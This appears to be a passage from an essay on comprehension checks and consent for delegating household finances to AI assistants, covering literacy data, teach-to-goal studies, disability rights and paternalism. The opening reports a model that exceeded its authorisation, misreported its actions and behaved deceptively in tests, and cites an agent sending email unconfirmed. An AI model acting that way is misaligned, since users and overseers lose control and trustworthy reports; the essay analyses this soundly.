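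OpenAI's own testing caught the problem. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than the earlier model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. An inaccurate report is especially bad for an informed householder, who might otherwise notice that the assistant had broken a limit they knew about.

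A comprehension check can't protect a householder against a model like this, but a £200 limit that the bank enforces can, and it works just as well if the householder failed the check.

### Regretting an instruction that one understood

People may be unhappy with a delegation even when the agent does what they told it to do. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send messages. One task was to have it write and send an email to a professor, using a test account.

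The students rated the email task 3.7 out of 5 for success, so most thought the agent had done a reasonable job. But they averaged 4.65 on whether they wanted it to ask before acting, far higher than for any other task. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the task's riskiest aspect. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, where the user accepts that the agent did the work well but regrets that it acted without asking.

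One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The student knew what they had authorised but hadn't foreseen that they would want to add or remove something after seeing the draft.

A householder can make the same mistake. They may know that the assistant can sign a 24-month phone contract, sincerely agree to that, and realize only when the contract arrives that they wanted to see it first. A quiz tests knowledge of the terms, which this householder already had, so a preview of the contract would have helped them more.

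The students also checked which file to submit for a graded assignment, a task the researchers had classed as higher-stakes than the email. The wish for the agent to ask first averaged just 2.4 for this task. The agent had only identified the file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. Stakes alone therefore seem a poor guide to when people want a say. The email differed from this task in several ways, and the study can't show which mattered most, but the students' comments suggest they minded losing the chance to stop the email.

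### Knowing the rule and no longer watching

A householder may also know what could go wrong and stop checking anyway. They take the quiz once, when the assistant is new and they are paying attention, but they have to keep supervising it for months, during which nearly every payment is correct.

Giving up may even be sensible for small bills. If one payment in 200 is wrong and each takes two minutes to check, the householder spends almost seven hours finding one mistake. Few people would do that to recover £15. But a householder who has got used to ignoring the assistant's messages about the water bill may also ignore the one about moving £20,000.

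The drivers who looked at their phones more after a month with cruise control may still have known that they were responsible for the car. People who do check can also miss problems. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people who weren't programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses, even though the researchers had explicitly warned them that the AI makes mistakes. The quality of an analysis is harder to judge than the amount of a payment, but a householder comparing two savings accounts on the assistant's advice is in much the same position as the people in that study.

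The check protects best where one informed decision at the start is enough. If a householder tells the assistant never to use accounts with a lock-in, that rule works even when they aren't paying attention, provided that the assistant obeys it. A householder who allows these accounts but plans to monitor the assistant has to keep paying attention, and passing the check can't guarantee that they will.

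### Effects on other people

Even if the assistant stays within its authority and the householder watches it closely, their consent waives only their own claims, not anyone else's.

Suppose a provider has two million customers, each with £5,000 in savings, and all their assistants run on the same model. One morning the model rates a bank as at risk of failing, and the assistants start moving their customers' savings out. If most of the money is there, close to £10 billion could leave the bank by lunchtime. Every one of those customers might have scored five out of five on the comprehension check and been happy with the transfer. But the bank's other customers, who never took the check or agreed to any of this, may be unable to withdraw their money.

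People have always been free to change banks without asking their neighbours, and bank runs can happen without AI. But separate households usually notice different things and act at different times, which spreads out the effect. When one system decides for all of them, they move together. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of human influence, which they call gradual disempowerment. It raises the same difficulty, since each household gives up only a little consumer choice and may fully understand that it is doing so.

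A sixth question about these effects would inform people without giving them much reason to act. A householder who learned about the danger to the bank and kept their £5,000 out of the assistant's control would lose the convenience and reduce the outflow by only 0.00005%. Someone who can act on all the accounts together should prevent this kind of harm, for example by making the provider spread large transfers over several days.

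### Whether informed people delegate less or keep a way back

A defender of the check can reply that these limits matter less if understanding makes people cautious from the start. Someone who really understands that the assistant may overstep, that they will stop watching, and that a lock-in can't be undone might hand over only the bills. Or they might hand over everything but cap the transfers and insist on easy-access accounts. Either choice would give the assistant less authority to exceed and lead to fewer irreversible mistakes. If millions of people did this, the combined effects would shrink too.

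The students' reactions give this some support. After using OpenClaw, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews, 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts, and nine said they would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. None ruled out using it. Their requests amount to keeping the ability to back out. However, they had just watched an agent send an email without stopping. When Wheeler and colleagues asked people about delegation in the abstract, fewer than one in ten explicitly asked to keep a veto.

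Mittal and colleagues' evidence is closer to what a quiz does, because some of their participants had lived through a failure while others had only read about it and found it plausible. Those who had only read about it were less willing to delegate in future, by nearly 0.9 points on a five-point scale. They were also more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced the failure tended to suggest better instructions or more checking.

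This fits the idea that describing a danger makes people cautious and prompts them to set limits. But the researchers didn't assign the experiences at random, and they recruited only frequent users of agents, so the experienced group would exclude anyone who had given up on agents after a failure. The result could also mean that people who only read about failures worry too much. Those who had been through one considered it less serious and easier to notice, perhaps because they had learned how to deal with it. One participant whose coding agent had changed too much discarded all its changes and redid the work. This was possible because software tools keep old versions, but a householder can't undo a signed contract that way.

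The reply is therefore plausible for the decisions where it matters most. A householder who learns that the savings can't be withdrawn for three years has an obvious and easy response, which is to tell the assistant to use another kind of account. The reply is less convincing for routine bills, where caution takes time every month and the worst outcome is usually a late fee. A provider that randomly assigned new customers to a quiz or a warning could test the reply by also recording which limits each group set and how many were still in place six months later.

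## Who would be refused

A check that improved the average householder's decisions would still turn some people away, and some groups more often than others. The household's five questions are short, but answering them takes reading, some arithmetic and enough energy to concentrate, and people differ widely in all three.

### Trouble with reading or numbers

The Survey of Adult Skills tests how well adults read, calculate and solve problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran the latest round in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. According to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, 31% of adults on average have low skills, meaning they score at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, on scales that go up to Level 5. The share is 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. Adults at this level typically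 struggle to find one explicitly stated fact in a short text, follow simple instructions, fill in a basic form or calculate with whole numbers.

Other figures from the same survey are lower because they count different people. *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives* (Meierkord, 2025) puts the share with low literacy, whatever their numeracy, at one in four. The OECD's *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive* puts the share who lack basic proficiency in all three of literacy, numeracy and problem solving at 18%. An assistant that reads its questions aloud could help many people who have trouble only with text, but it would help less with the 18%, who may also find it hard to work out what a three-year lock-in means for next winter's boiler.

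The survey covers people aged 16 to 65, which leaves out most pensioners. Older adults generally have lower skills, so the share of all householders who would struggle is probably higher than these figures.

None of this translates directly into a failure rate for the household's check. Someone who reads poorly may know exactly what the assistant is allowed to spend, and many good readers skim, which may be partly why about a third of American adults failed the biobank quiz. But even a moderate link between skills and passing would make people with low skills a disproportionate share of those refused. In England, 240 of every 1,000 adults have low skills. Suppose 60% of them failed the check at the first attempt, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 296 of the 1,000 would fail, and 144 of those, almost half, would have low skills.

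Those failure rates are invented, and a longer check would probably produce higher ones. The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* reports that 60% of adults with a tertiary education reach Level 3 in literacy, compared with 12% of those who left school before upper secondary level. At Level 3, people can interpret and combine information across long or complex texts. A provider that explains the delegation in several pages of terms, as the standard view of consent seems to require, is writing at a level that only a minority of its customers reach.

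Some low scorers can read well in another language. The 2023 figures include people who couldn't take the full test because of a language barrier and answered only a few background questions in one of 43 languages. Of these, 91% were born abroad, and 31% had at least a post-secondary qualification. The OECD estimated their scores from their background, and they account for 1.6 percentage points of the 31% who scored low. An assistant that speaks their language could easily avoid most of these false fails.

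### How many pass after another explanation

Medical researchers have used a method called "teach to goal" with people who are likely to find consent forms hard. They read a simple form aloud, ask questions about it, correct any wrong answers and ask again. Sugarman and Paasche-Orlow (2006), in *Confirming Comprehension of Informed Consent as a Protection of Human Subjects*, discuss a study by Sudore and colleagues that used this method. The researchers recruited 204 people aged 50 or over for a trial of advance directives, documents in which people record what medical care they would want if they could no longer say so. The participants' average age was 61, and 40% had limited literacy. The form was at the reading level of an American 11- or 12-year-old, and there were seven questions.

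Only 28% answered every question correctly after the first reading. This rose to 80% after a second pass, and 98% of those who went through the process eventually answered everything correctly. A one-attempt rule would therefore have excluded 72% of the group, even though nearly everyone could eventually pass.

Requiring full marks probably makes these people look more confused than they were. If mistakes are independent, an 83% chance of answering each question correctly would produce a pass rate that low, so many who failed at first may have missed only one or two questions.

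*“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results from a jail. Trained staff read a consent form aloud to 129 older inmates (average age 59), with no time limit. The inmates then answered nine questions about the study's purpose, procedures and risks, who could take part, and participants' rights.

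| Share who had answered everything correctly | Sudore and colleagues | Ahalt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After the first attempt | 28% | 46% |
| After the second | 80% | 90% |
| By the end | 98% | 97% |

The researchers excluded the four inmates who still had wrong answers after three attempts. All four had been ready to sign the form, so without the questions the study would have enrolled them, along with the 66 others whose initial misunderstandings the staff could now correct.

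The two studies used different questions about different research, so they don't show that people in jail understand consent forms better than other older people. They also share some researchers, who had plenty of practice with the method. And a right answer just after a correction can come from short-term memory, as the later quizzes in the Botswana trial suggest. Still, both studies found that most people who would fail a single quiz can give the right answers after one more explanation, at least on the same day. An assistant that refused after one attempt would exclude mostly people it could have taught in a few minutes.

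### Small gaps between groups

In Sudore and colleagues' study, participants with lower literacy needed more passes. Black participants also needed more, even after the researchers adjusted for literacy and other characteristics. Participants whose first language wasn't English needed more passes too, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

A later study of patients having procedures for pain, *Assessment of the Factors Influencing the Patient's Comprehension of the Informed Consent*, found a similar pattern. The odds of poor understanding rose with age. They were about 2.9 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 4.7 times as high for patients of other races. Neither study shows why. Possible reasons include unequal schooling, distrust of doctors, and staff explaining less well to some patients or marking their answers more harshly.

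Speaking instead of writing doesn't remove such gaps. *Health literacy predicts participant understanding of orally-presented informed consent information* reports that people who find medical information hard to use tend to understand less of the consent information they are told.

Requiring a perfect score widens small differences between groups. Suppose one group of customers has a 90% chance of getting each of the household's five questions right, and another has an 80% chance. Then 59% of the first group and 33% of the second get full marks, so a gap of 10 points on each question becomes a gap of 26 points in the pass rate. If four out of five is enough, 92% and 74% pass, a gap of 18 points. A provider could refuse far more of its Black customers without asking about race or intending that result, and it wouldn't notice unless it checked refusals by race.

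Teaching and retesting people should narrow the gap in who passes, because nearly everyone eventually does, but those who need three rounds still spend longer on the check and are told more often that they are wrong. Some will give up, as many did at the Personal Genome Project's exam. The 98% figure from Sudore and colleagues' study includes only people who engaged with the process.

### Screening for decision-making capacity

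Ahalt and colleagues warn that excluding those four inmates may have left people with dementia underrepresented in their study. People who struggle to read forms usually have full capacity to decide about their own savings, but people with advanced dementia may not, however simple the wording.

Researchers normally assess capacity with an interview. The best-known instrument, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, covers four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options and expressing a choice. It has no fixed pass mark, so how many people with dementia or schizophrenia "fail" depends on the cutoff each research team chooses. The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) is a quicker screen with ten questions worth up to two points each, and a low score is a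 reason to assess the person more closely.

A quiz tests only understanding, the first of the four abilities. A householder might correctly say that his savings could be locked in for three years, but have a delusion that the bank manager is a secret relative who will always let him withdraw them. He would score five out of five without appreciating that the lock-in applies to him. His neighbour may forget whether the lock-in lasts two years or three, and so fail the question about savings. She still has the capacity to decide, because she can explain sensibly that she needs a new boiler and wants nothing she can't withdraw.

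Relias Media's *No one-size-fits-all tool for assessing capacity* describes a practical compromise worked out by Washington University's Alzheimer's Disease Research Center in St. Louis. A social worker goes through the consent form with each volunteer and asks nine open questions, such as "Why are you here?", then writes down the answers word for word. A spouse, adult child or close friend sits in but doesn't help with the answers. Some volunteers return every year for 25 years, so staff repeat the main points annually and give a short true-or-false quiz with a pass mark of 80%.

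Virginia Buckles, the centre's executive director, says the interview focuses on understanding and doesn't measure all four abilities. How much a poor result matters depends on the study's risk. If the risk is minimal, the volunteer's own consent can be enough. If the social worker is unsure about someone's capacity, the centre may ask a legally authorised representative to decide, and for moderate or severe dementia it requires the representative's signature as well. Some experts think outsiders should do these assessments, but Buckles calls that impractical and asks who would pay.

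The household's assistant has none of these safeguards. It doesn't have the householder's medical history, nobody else sits in on the check, and it can't easily tell confusion from boredom. Its provider would also gain from a pass, which is a worse conflict of interest than a social worker's. A provider that stored the results could harm customers even if it never refused anyone, because a relative in a dispute over money might present "failed twice in March" as evidence of incapacity.

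Repeated explanation seems to help some people whose thinking is impaired. Ahalt and colleagues cite two systematic reviews that found longer discussions and test-and-feedback methods effective, and they say such methods have measurably benefited older adults and people with mental illness. Good evidence was lacking for videos and interactive programs, which is a concern for any plan to replace the social worker with a tutorial. *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, the protocol for a trial about planning future care, has staff read the form aloud word for word, print it in large type and repeat their explanations until the person understands. But *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, another protocol, excludes patients who can't pass after three attempts.

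Teaching has limits, because somebody with a failing memory may follow an explanation in the morning and forget it by the evening, when the assistant moves the money. Timing also matters, since a five-question quiz at bedtime would partly measure tiredness. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity*, a systematic review, includes a British project with older cancer patients in which the researchers had to deal with fatigue, frailty and fluctuating capacity. They used loosely structured interviews that let patients talk freely. An assistant could likewise ask one question a day, at an hour when the householder is usually alert.

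### The objection from disability rights

Some human rights lawyers object to any test of this kind, even one given carefully. They rely mainly on the 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. The article specifically protects their equal right to control their own financial affairs.

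In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and duties and to act on them, for instance by signing a contract. Mental capacity means the skills a person uses to make decisions, which vary in everyone. The committee holds that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away legal capacity.

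The committee therefore rejects the functional test, under which people lose the right to make a particular decision if they can't understand and weigh it. It argues that authorities apply such tests in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, while others may make foolish decisions without being tested. It also objects that assessors presume they can accurately judge how another person's mind works, then deny a basic right based on that judgment. States should instead offer support, such as accessible information or a trusted person who helps with the decision. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, rather than on their own view of the person's interests.

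If only one company among several required the quiz, it could fairly answer that the quiz takes away nobody's legal capacity. The householder who fails can still open a savings account, sign a phone contract or appoint a human attorney. That answer is much weaker if a law obliges every provider to test its customers, because then the state stops some people from appointing an agent that others may appoint. The treaty also requires states to act against discrimination by private businesses, and it defines discrimination by effect as well as purpose. Giving everyone the same quiz, with no allowance for a disability, might therefore still count as discrimination.

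One reply from defenders of capacity tests is that the objection would rule out checks even in cases that clearly need them. If a caller persuades a man with advanced dementia to tell his assistant to send £20,000 to a stranger, carrying out the instruction does nothing for his equality. Somebody has to decide whether the words express what he wants, and that requires some judgment about what he understands.

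They also argue that a functional test needn't discriminate. Under England's Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to decide, which ties the test to disability. A legislature could drop that condition and test anyone's ability to decide. The Act already forbids treating people as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed.

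The most awkward reply is that the committee's own fallback, interpreting somebody's will and preferences for them, still leaves another person making the decision and requires some way of telling when it is necessary. Defenders suspect that this would be a capacity test under another name. Some governments have doubts too. When Australia and Canada ratified the treaty, both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

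The committee can answer that deciding by what the man would want leads to different decisions from deciding by what is good for him, which seems right. But someone still has to judge what he would want when he can't tell us. The objection is strongest against the running example, a single quiz with no help and a flat refusal for anyone who fails. It is weaker against someone who sits down with the man, explains the transfer in several ways and still finds that he has no idea where the money is going.

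### What a refusal costs

The people most likely to fail the check are often those with the most to gain from an assistant. Someone who struggles to find the due date on an electricity bill would benefit greatly from software that reads the bill and pays it on time, while a confident reader with a spreadsheet would save perhaps an hour a month.

Going without help would also hurt them more. OECD figures show that workers with low skills earn about five dollars an hour less than those with medium skills, and that three in ten adults with low skills are outside the labour market, compared with two in ten of those with medium skills. A £15 late fee takes a larger share of a small income. Adults with low skills are also markedly less likely to report good health, and illness makes it harder to fill in a form.

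Instead of doing their own paperwork, some people who are refused will give a neighbour their bank password, which is riskier than using an assistant that has limits and keeps records. Others will switch to a provider without a check. In both cases, the provider that refused them has protected its own record but left them worse off.

Refusal can do more harm outside household finance. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes telephone chatbots in Ghana that ask about symptoms and advise people whether to seek care. Some users have no convenient clinic, so the chatbot may be the main basis for their decision. Requiring a comprehension check would leave the worst-informed patients with no advice. In tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, software can read X-rays without a radiologist. Turning away a patient who doesn't understand the software could leave an infection untreated, and other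 people might catch it. The paper is conceptual and has no data from patients, but a comprehension check seems unlikely to be the right response to the concerns about consent it raises.

Surveys provide little evidence about what people with low skills would want. Wheeler and colleagues had few novices in their sample and acknowledge that less experienced users may think about delegation differently.

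### Older drivers and Tesla's software

A serious argument on the other side is that the same difficulty that makes an assistant useful to someone can make them bad at supervising it. Tesla's marketing to older drivers has made this problem more visible. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a company video in which Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego, uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to visit her family and run errands. "I don't have to wait for someone," she says. Tesla also tells owners that the software can't replace an attentive driver.

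Brian White, a lawyer who handles car crash cases, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would benefit most from such a car are often "the ones least able to supervise one". He argued that drivers who use the software because of slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems are poor backups for it for the same reasons.

That is a lawyer's opinion, and personal injury lawyers have an interest in Tesla's liability. The research in the article supports it only indirectly, because it covers how older people drive rather than how they supervise software. A University of Iowa study found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals and in crashes involving right turns. The researchers suggested that declining vision, slower reactions and reduced flexibility might explain this.

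American regulators are investigating cases in which cars using Tesla's software ran red lights, and they initially identified six crashes of this kind. So the software may fail at traffic signals, where older drivers are also more likely to make mistakes. A backup is of little use if it tends to fail in the same situations as the system it backs up. The same problem would arise at home if an assistant fell for a fraudulent email that would also have fooled the householder.

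A quiz wouldn't help with this. Lois could probably answer both of Tesla's questions correctly, but knowing that she is responsible for the car won't help her brake sooner. Somebody would have to watch a driver supervise the software to find out whether they can do it.

In other respects, delegating household tasks demands less of people than driving does. A driver may have a second or two to react to a red light, but a provider can give a householder a day to stop a large transfer, so slow reactions matter very little. Poor eyesight matters less if the assistant reads its messages aloud. Memory problems still matter, because someone who has forgotten what they authorised can't recognise that a payment breaks the rules. A cap that the bank enforces would protect people with memory problems better than either a quiz or a refusal.

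What each person would do otherwise also matters. Without the software, Lois might drive herself, with the same eyesight and reactions, or she might wait for a lift. The software could be better than her own driving and still be worse than a taxi. Similarly, a poorly supervised assistant may still pay more bills on time than a forgetful householder would alone.

### Whether people who know less are keener to use AI

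People who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, according to Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. A provider might expect the opposite, and so assume that few people who know little about AI would ever reach the check. Of 301 people surveyed online for the paper, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 insurance executives surveyed said that they would aim AI products at customers who know more.

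Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Students who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to have a chatbot write their assignments, and American adults who scored lower more often preferred an AI to a human for various tasks. The researchers attribute this to a sense of magic, which people who don't know how AI works feel more strongly when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging how funny a joke is. People who knew less were keener on AI even though they rated it less capable and feared its effects more.

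The last study suggests this may not hold for household bills. Some of its 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to call for human qualities, like writing an opinion piece, and the others considered tasks that machines obviously can do, like checking facts. In the first group, people who got six more answers right on the 17-question knowledge test rated their preference for AI about 0.7 points lower on a seven-point scale, on average. In the second group, people who got six more right rated it about 0.5 points higher.

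Paying the electricity bill doesn't seem to require human qualities, so the people most eager to delegate it may be those who know a good deal about AI. Haggling with a phone company or deciding what the family can afford seems more human, and may appeal more to people who know less about AI. An assistant that offers to do all of these tasks could attract both groups.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the one study in the set that asked people, 401 adults, which of five kinds of AI tool they had actually used. The overall link between lower knowledge and more use held up, but it came mainly from less common tools, such as image generators and health apps. The odds of having used such a tool fell by about a third with each standard deviation of extra knowledge. For writing assistants like ChatGPT, the link was small and not statistically significant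 after adjustment for age, income and a few other traits. It was significant with the original paper's adjustments, so Inouzhe Valdes doesn't rule out a link.

People with less knowledge were more likely to have tried the less common tools, but they didn't necessarily use them more intensively. A household assistant with access to a bank account could resemble the less common tools, because it is new to most people, or the more common ones, because people often reach it through a familiar chat window. The reanalysis was also done after the fact and relies on what people said they had used. Neither paper shows that teaching people about AI would make them less willing to use it, because nobody assigned the knowledge at random.

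Neither paper measures what the household's check measures, since a person can know nothing about training data and still understand that the assistant may spend up to £200. But if people who misunderstand the terms are keener to delegate, a provider will refuse a larger share of its applicants than a survey of the public would predict. Suppose 300 of 1,000 householders don't understand the terms, and 40% of them apply, compared with 20% of the other 700. Then 120 of the 260 applicants, or 46%, don't understand what they are handing over. The biobank quiz found the opposite bias, with higher scorers more willing to join. A provider could find out which pattern applies to its assistant by putting the five questions to people who have asked for it and to people who haven't.

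## Whether refusing is paternalistic

A householder who fails the check and must keep paying the bills by hand may reasonably object that the decision was none of the assistant's business. The money belongs to the household, and many of the people who fail would gain more than most from the help. Refusing them for their own good looks like paternalism, which is interfering with people's choices for their benefit. The best-known defence of such interference is an old example about a bridge.

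### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's distinction

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a person about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. Mill argues that if there is no time for a warning, anyone may seize the person and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the person "does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill thought that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person taking the risk can judge whether it is worth taking, so others should warn them and do no more. He made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

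Mill accepted a rule that sellers must label poisons as dangerous, since no buyer could wish not to know that. But he opposed making every buyer produce a doctor's certificate, because that would always cost money and would sometimes keep the poison from people with a good use for it. A mandatory comprehension check is closer to the certificate than to a disclosure requirement like the label, because it makes people satisfy somebody else before they can go ahead.

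Read literally, Mill favours an assistant that explains the three-year lock-in and then follows its instructions. The lock-in is a danger rather than a certain harm, because many households won't need the money within three years, and the assistant has plenty of time to mention it.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), built on the bridge example to separate two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes with a choice only to make sure it is informed and voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. He thought others may stop someone long enough to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary, and may prevent it if it isn't. He also thought the choice should have to be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. Feinberg was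 writing about what the criminal law may forbid, so some of his argument may not apply to a company that sells software.

### The best case for the check

Mill's rule about warnings depends on the person understanding the warning. Suppose a stranger shouts that a bridge is about to collapse, and a walker wearing headphones waves back and keeps going. The walker still doesn't know about the danger, so grabbing their arm seems as reasonable as it would have been if there had been no time to shout.

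People who sign consent forms sometimes resemble this walker. Relias Media's *Improve informed consent* interviews Michael Paasche-Orlow, a Boston University doctor who has studied how people read the forms. He found that even when forms stated clearly that nobody would compensate volunteers for injuries, readers assumed the researchers would pay, because billing the volunteer seemed absurd. A householder could just as easily read that the household bears fraud losses and still believe that the bank will refund them.

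A check tests whether the householder understands the warning, without judging where their savings should go. Someone who gets all five answers right can still choose the locked account, even if their boiler is showing signs of trouble, and the assistant then opens it. People who already understood the choice lose a few minutes, which is a small inconvenience if the check catches others who were about to do something they didn't want.

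Whether a provider's check is of this kind depends on how the assistant treats people who pass and then choose badly. If the assistant stalls, recommends the easy-access account a third time, or sets a harder quiz, the provider is judging the choice itself.

If a provider justifies the check purely by the losses it prevents, the same reasoning would justify refusing some people who pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for medicine. If informed consent exists to protect patients from harm, it is unclear why doctors should respect a patient's decision when many of them are fairly certain that it goes against her medical interests. Similarly, an assistant that knows the household's finances might be fairly certain that the locked account is a mistake, even if the householder passes the check. The soft defence therefore has to rest on what the householder wants,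 as Mill's does.

### Someone who can never pass

All this assumes the stop is temporary. In the two teach-to-goal studies of older people, 2% or 3% never answered everything correctly, even after several explanations. If the same were true of a provider's two million customers, 40,000 to 60,000 would never pass the check.

Imagine that one of them is a widower whose wife always dealt with the money. He has tried the quiz on and off for a year, and his gas bill is late again. He knows that the assistant would pay his bills and that he can tell it to stop, but he can't remember what a fixed term is, and he confuses the limit on payments with his account balance.

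On Feinberg's definition, the check hasn't become hard paternalism just because it has lasted so long. A stranger who has hold of a confused walker doesn't have to let go after five minutes if the walker is still confused. Similarly, preventing the widower's choice remains soft paternalism for as long as he doesn't understand what he would be agreeing to, because his choice isn't informed.

But the stranger was entitled to hold on because the walker didn't want to end up in the river. The widower does want someone to pay his gas bill, and he would want it just as much if he understood fixed terms. Refusing to pay it frustrates a wish that he has and understands, and by that standard the refusal comes close to hard paternalism. But he also says that he wants to be able to get at his savings, so an assistant that keeps them out of locked accounts is doing what he wants, even though he couldn't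 explain how such an account works. Refusing the whole handover ignores this difference between the bill and the savings.

He might also say, "I'll never follow this. Just use your judgement." That could waive his need to understand the details, as it does for patients who ask a doctor to decide. But to delegate the decision about his savings, he would at least have to understand that he might not be able to withdraw the money for three years. If he can't remember that for the length of a conversation, his trust in the assistant isn't much reason to let it decide.

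### Miller and Wertheimer's two trials

Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), argue that turning away someone like the widower can wrong him. They oppose the "autonomous authorization" model, which requires substantial understanding for valid consent and which Faden and Beauchamp set out most fully. Most people who accept this model still don't treat trials as unethical when many patients have the therapeutic misconception, and Miller and Wertheimer take this inconsistency as evidence against the model. The evidence is weak, because people also resist conclusions that are merely inconvenient.

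Their comparison of two trials is more persuasive. The director of PRIM&R, an American organisation for people who work in research ethics and oversight, summarises it in a tribute to Wertheimer.

The first trial randomly assigns patients to one of two standard treatments for depression, which doctors expect to have similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain this clearly, but some patients still believe the doctor will pick the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to reject these patients' consent, because the patients agreed freely after receiving adequate information. They also think it would be unfair, because the patients want to take part and can expect to do at least as well as they would outside the trial.

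The second trial compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. Its risks and benefits are much less certain, and some patients will get no active treatment. A patient who believes that the doctor will choose what is best for them has missed the main disadvantage of joining. Miller and Wertheimer accept that in this case the misconception makes the patient's consent invalid.

Both groups of patients have the same false belief, but it could harm one group more than the other, so Miller and Wertheimer conclude that the understanding required should depend on the risks and benefits of what people are agreeing to. They consider consent valid when researchers treat participants fairly in reaching decisions that fit the participants' preferences and values. Researchers must still try in good faith to explain even a low-risk study, and other protections, such as ethics review, must be in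 place.

By the same reasoning, the widower's bills differ from his savings. Suppose he wrongly believes that a person at the company checks every payment. If the assistant pays ordinary bills reliably, the mistake makes him no worse off. But if he believes the same about transfers of his savings, that might be why he agrees to them at all, and the mistake could cost him a great deal.

The argument also appeals to fairness to researchers, who need notice of when they may rely on somebody's consent, and there are reasonable limits to how far they must go in making people understand. But the need for notice also gives a provider some reason to favor a quiz, because it can see a customer's score but not what the customer understands. If the law made every handover depend on real understanding, a provider could never be sure that it had permission, even from a customer who answered every question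 correctly.

### Where a sliding standard goes wrong

A standard that varies with the risks and benefits requires someone to judge them first. The household has no ethics committee to do this, and a provider that earns a commission on fixed-term accounts has a motive to classify them as low-risk.

A sliding standard can also bring back hard paternalism without anyone noticing. Suppose two householders who understand savings equally well each ask the assistant to move £10,000, one into an easy-access account and the other into shares, and the second has to answer more questions. The extra questions are defensible if they reflect how much she could lose by being mistaken, which was Feinberg's reason for a varying standard, but not if the assistant asks them because it disapproves of shares. The quiz would be the same in either case, so a provider should set the list of high-stakes actions in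 advance and apply it to everyone who requests one, including customers whose plans it likes.

PRIM&R's director finds Miller and Wertheimer's argument thought-provoking but has a different objection. She doubts that researchers should care less about whether people know they are in research when the risk is lower. Research aims at general knowledge, and its procedures follow a protocol instead of the patient's individual needs. In her view, respecting volunteers means always caring whether they understand this, even in a trial that will do them no harm.

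She seems right about that fact, and the household equivalent is that a person should know they have handed over authority, not just asked for advice, even if the assistant only ever pays the water bill. Millum and Bromwich arrive at much the same minimum by considering what consenting involves. The fair-transaction account is more convincing for everything beyond that minimum, such as how a fixed term works or who bears a loss from fraud, because the importance of a mistake about these details depends on what the assistant is allowed to do.

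### The case for excluding everyone who fails

Paasche-Orlow takes a stricter view. He wants researchers to ask volunteers to explain the study in their own words and to correct their mistakes, much as in the teach-to-goal studies. He doesn't think volunteers need to remember every detail, but he wants them to show that they grasp the key points before they join. He would not enrol people who hold on to a misconception whatever the researcher says. Critics warn that this scares people off. He answers that enrolment isn't the only goal, and that researchers should want volunteers "who actually understand what they've gotten into".

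Paasche-Orlow partly agrees with Miller and Wertheimer. They too expect researchers to explain the study and, in general, to enrol people only when reasonably confident that they understand it. He suggests that ethics committees ask for written proof of comprehension particularly in studies with higher risks or vulnerable volunteers. They disagree about a small group of people who still misunderstand a low-risk study after repeated correction but would do well in it. Paasche-Orlow would exclude them, while Miller and Wertheimer would let them in. About half of the biobank experts whom Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed would also let them in, partly because biobanks carry so little risk.

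Paasche-Orlow also expects a more rigorous process to lead to fewer dropouts and disgruntled volunteers. This is plausible, though he offers no figures in the interview. It is mainly a reason to explain things well. Not knowing about fixed terms won't upset a householder who is content to have the assistant pay the gas bill.

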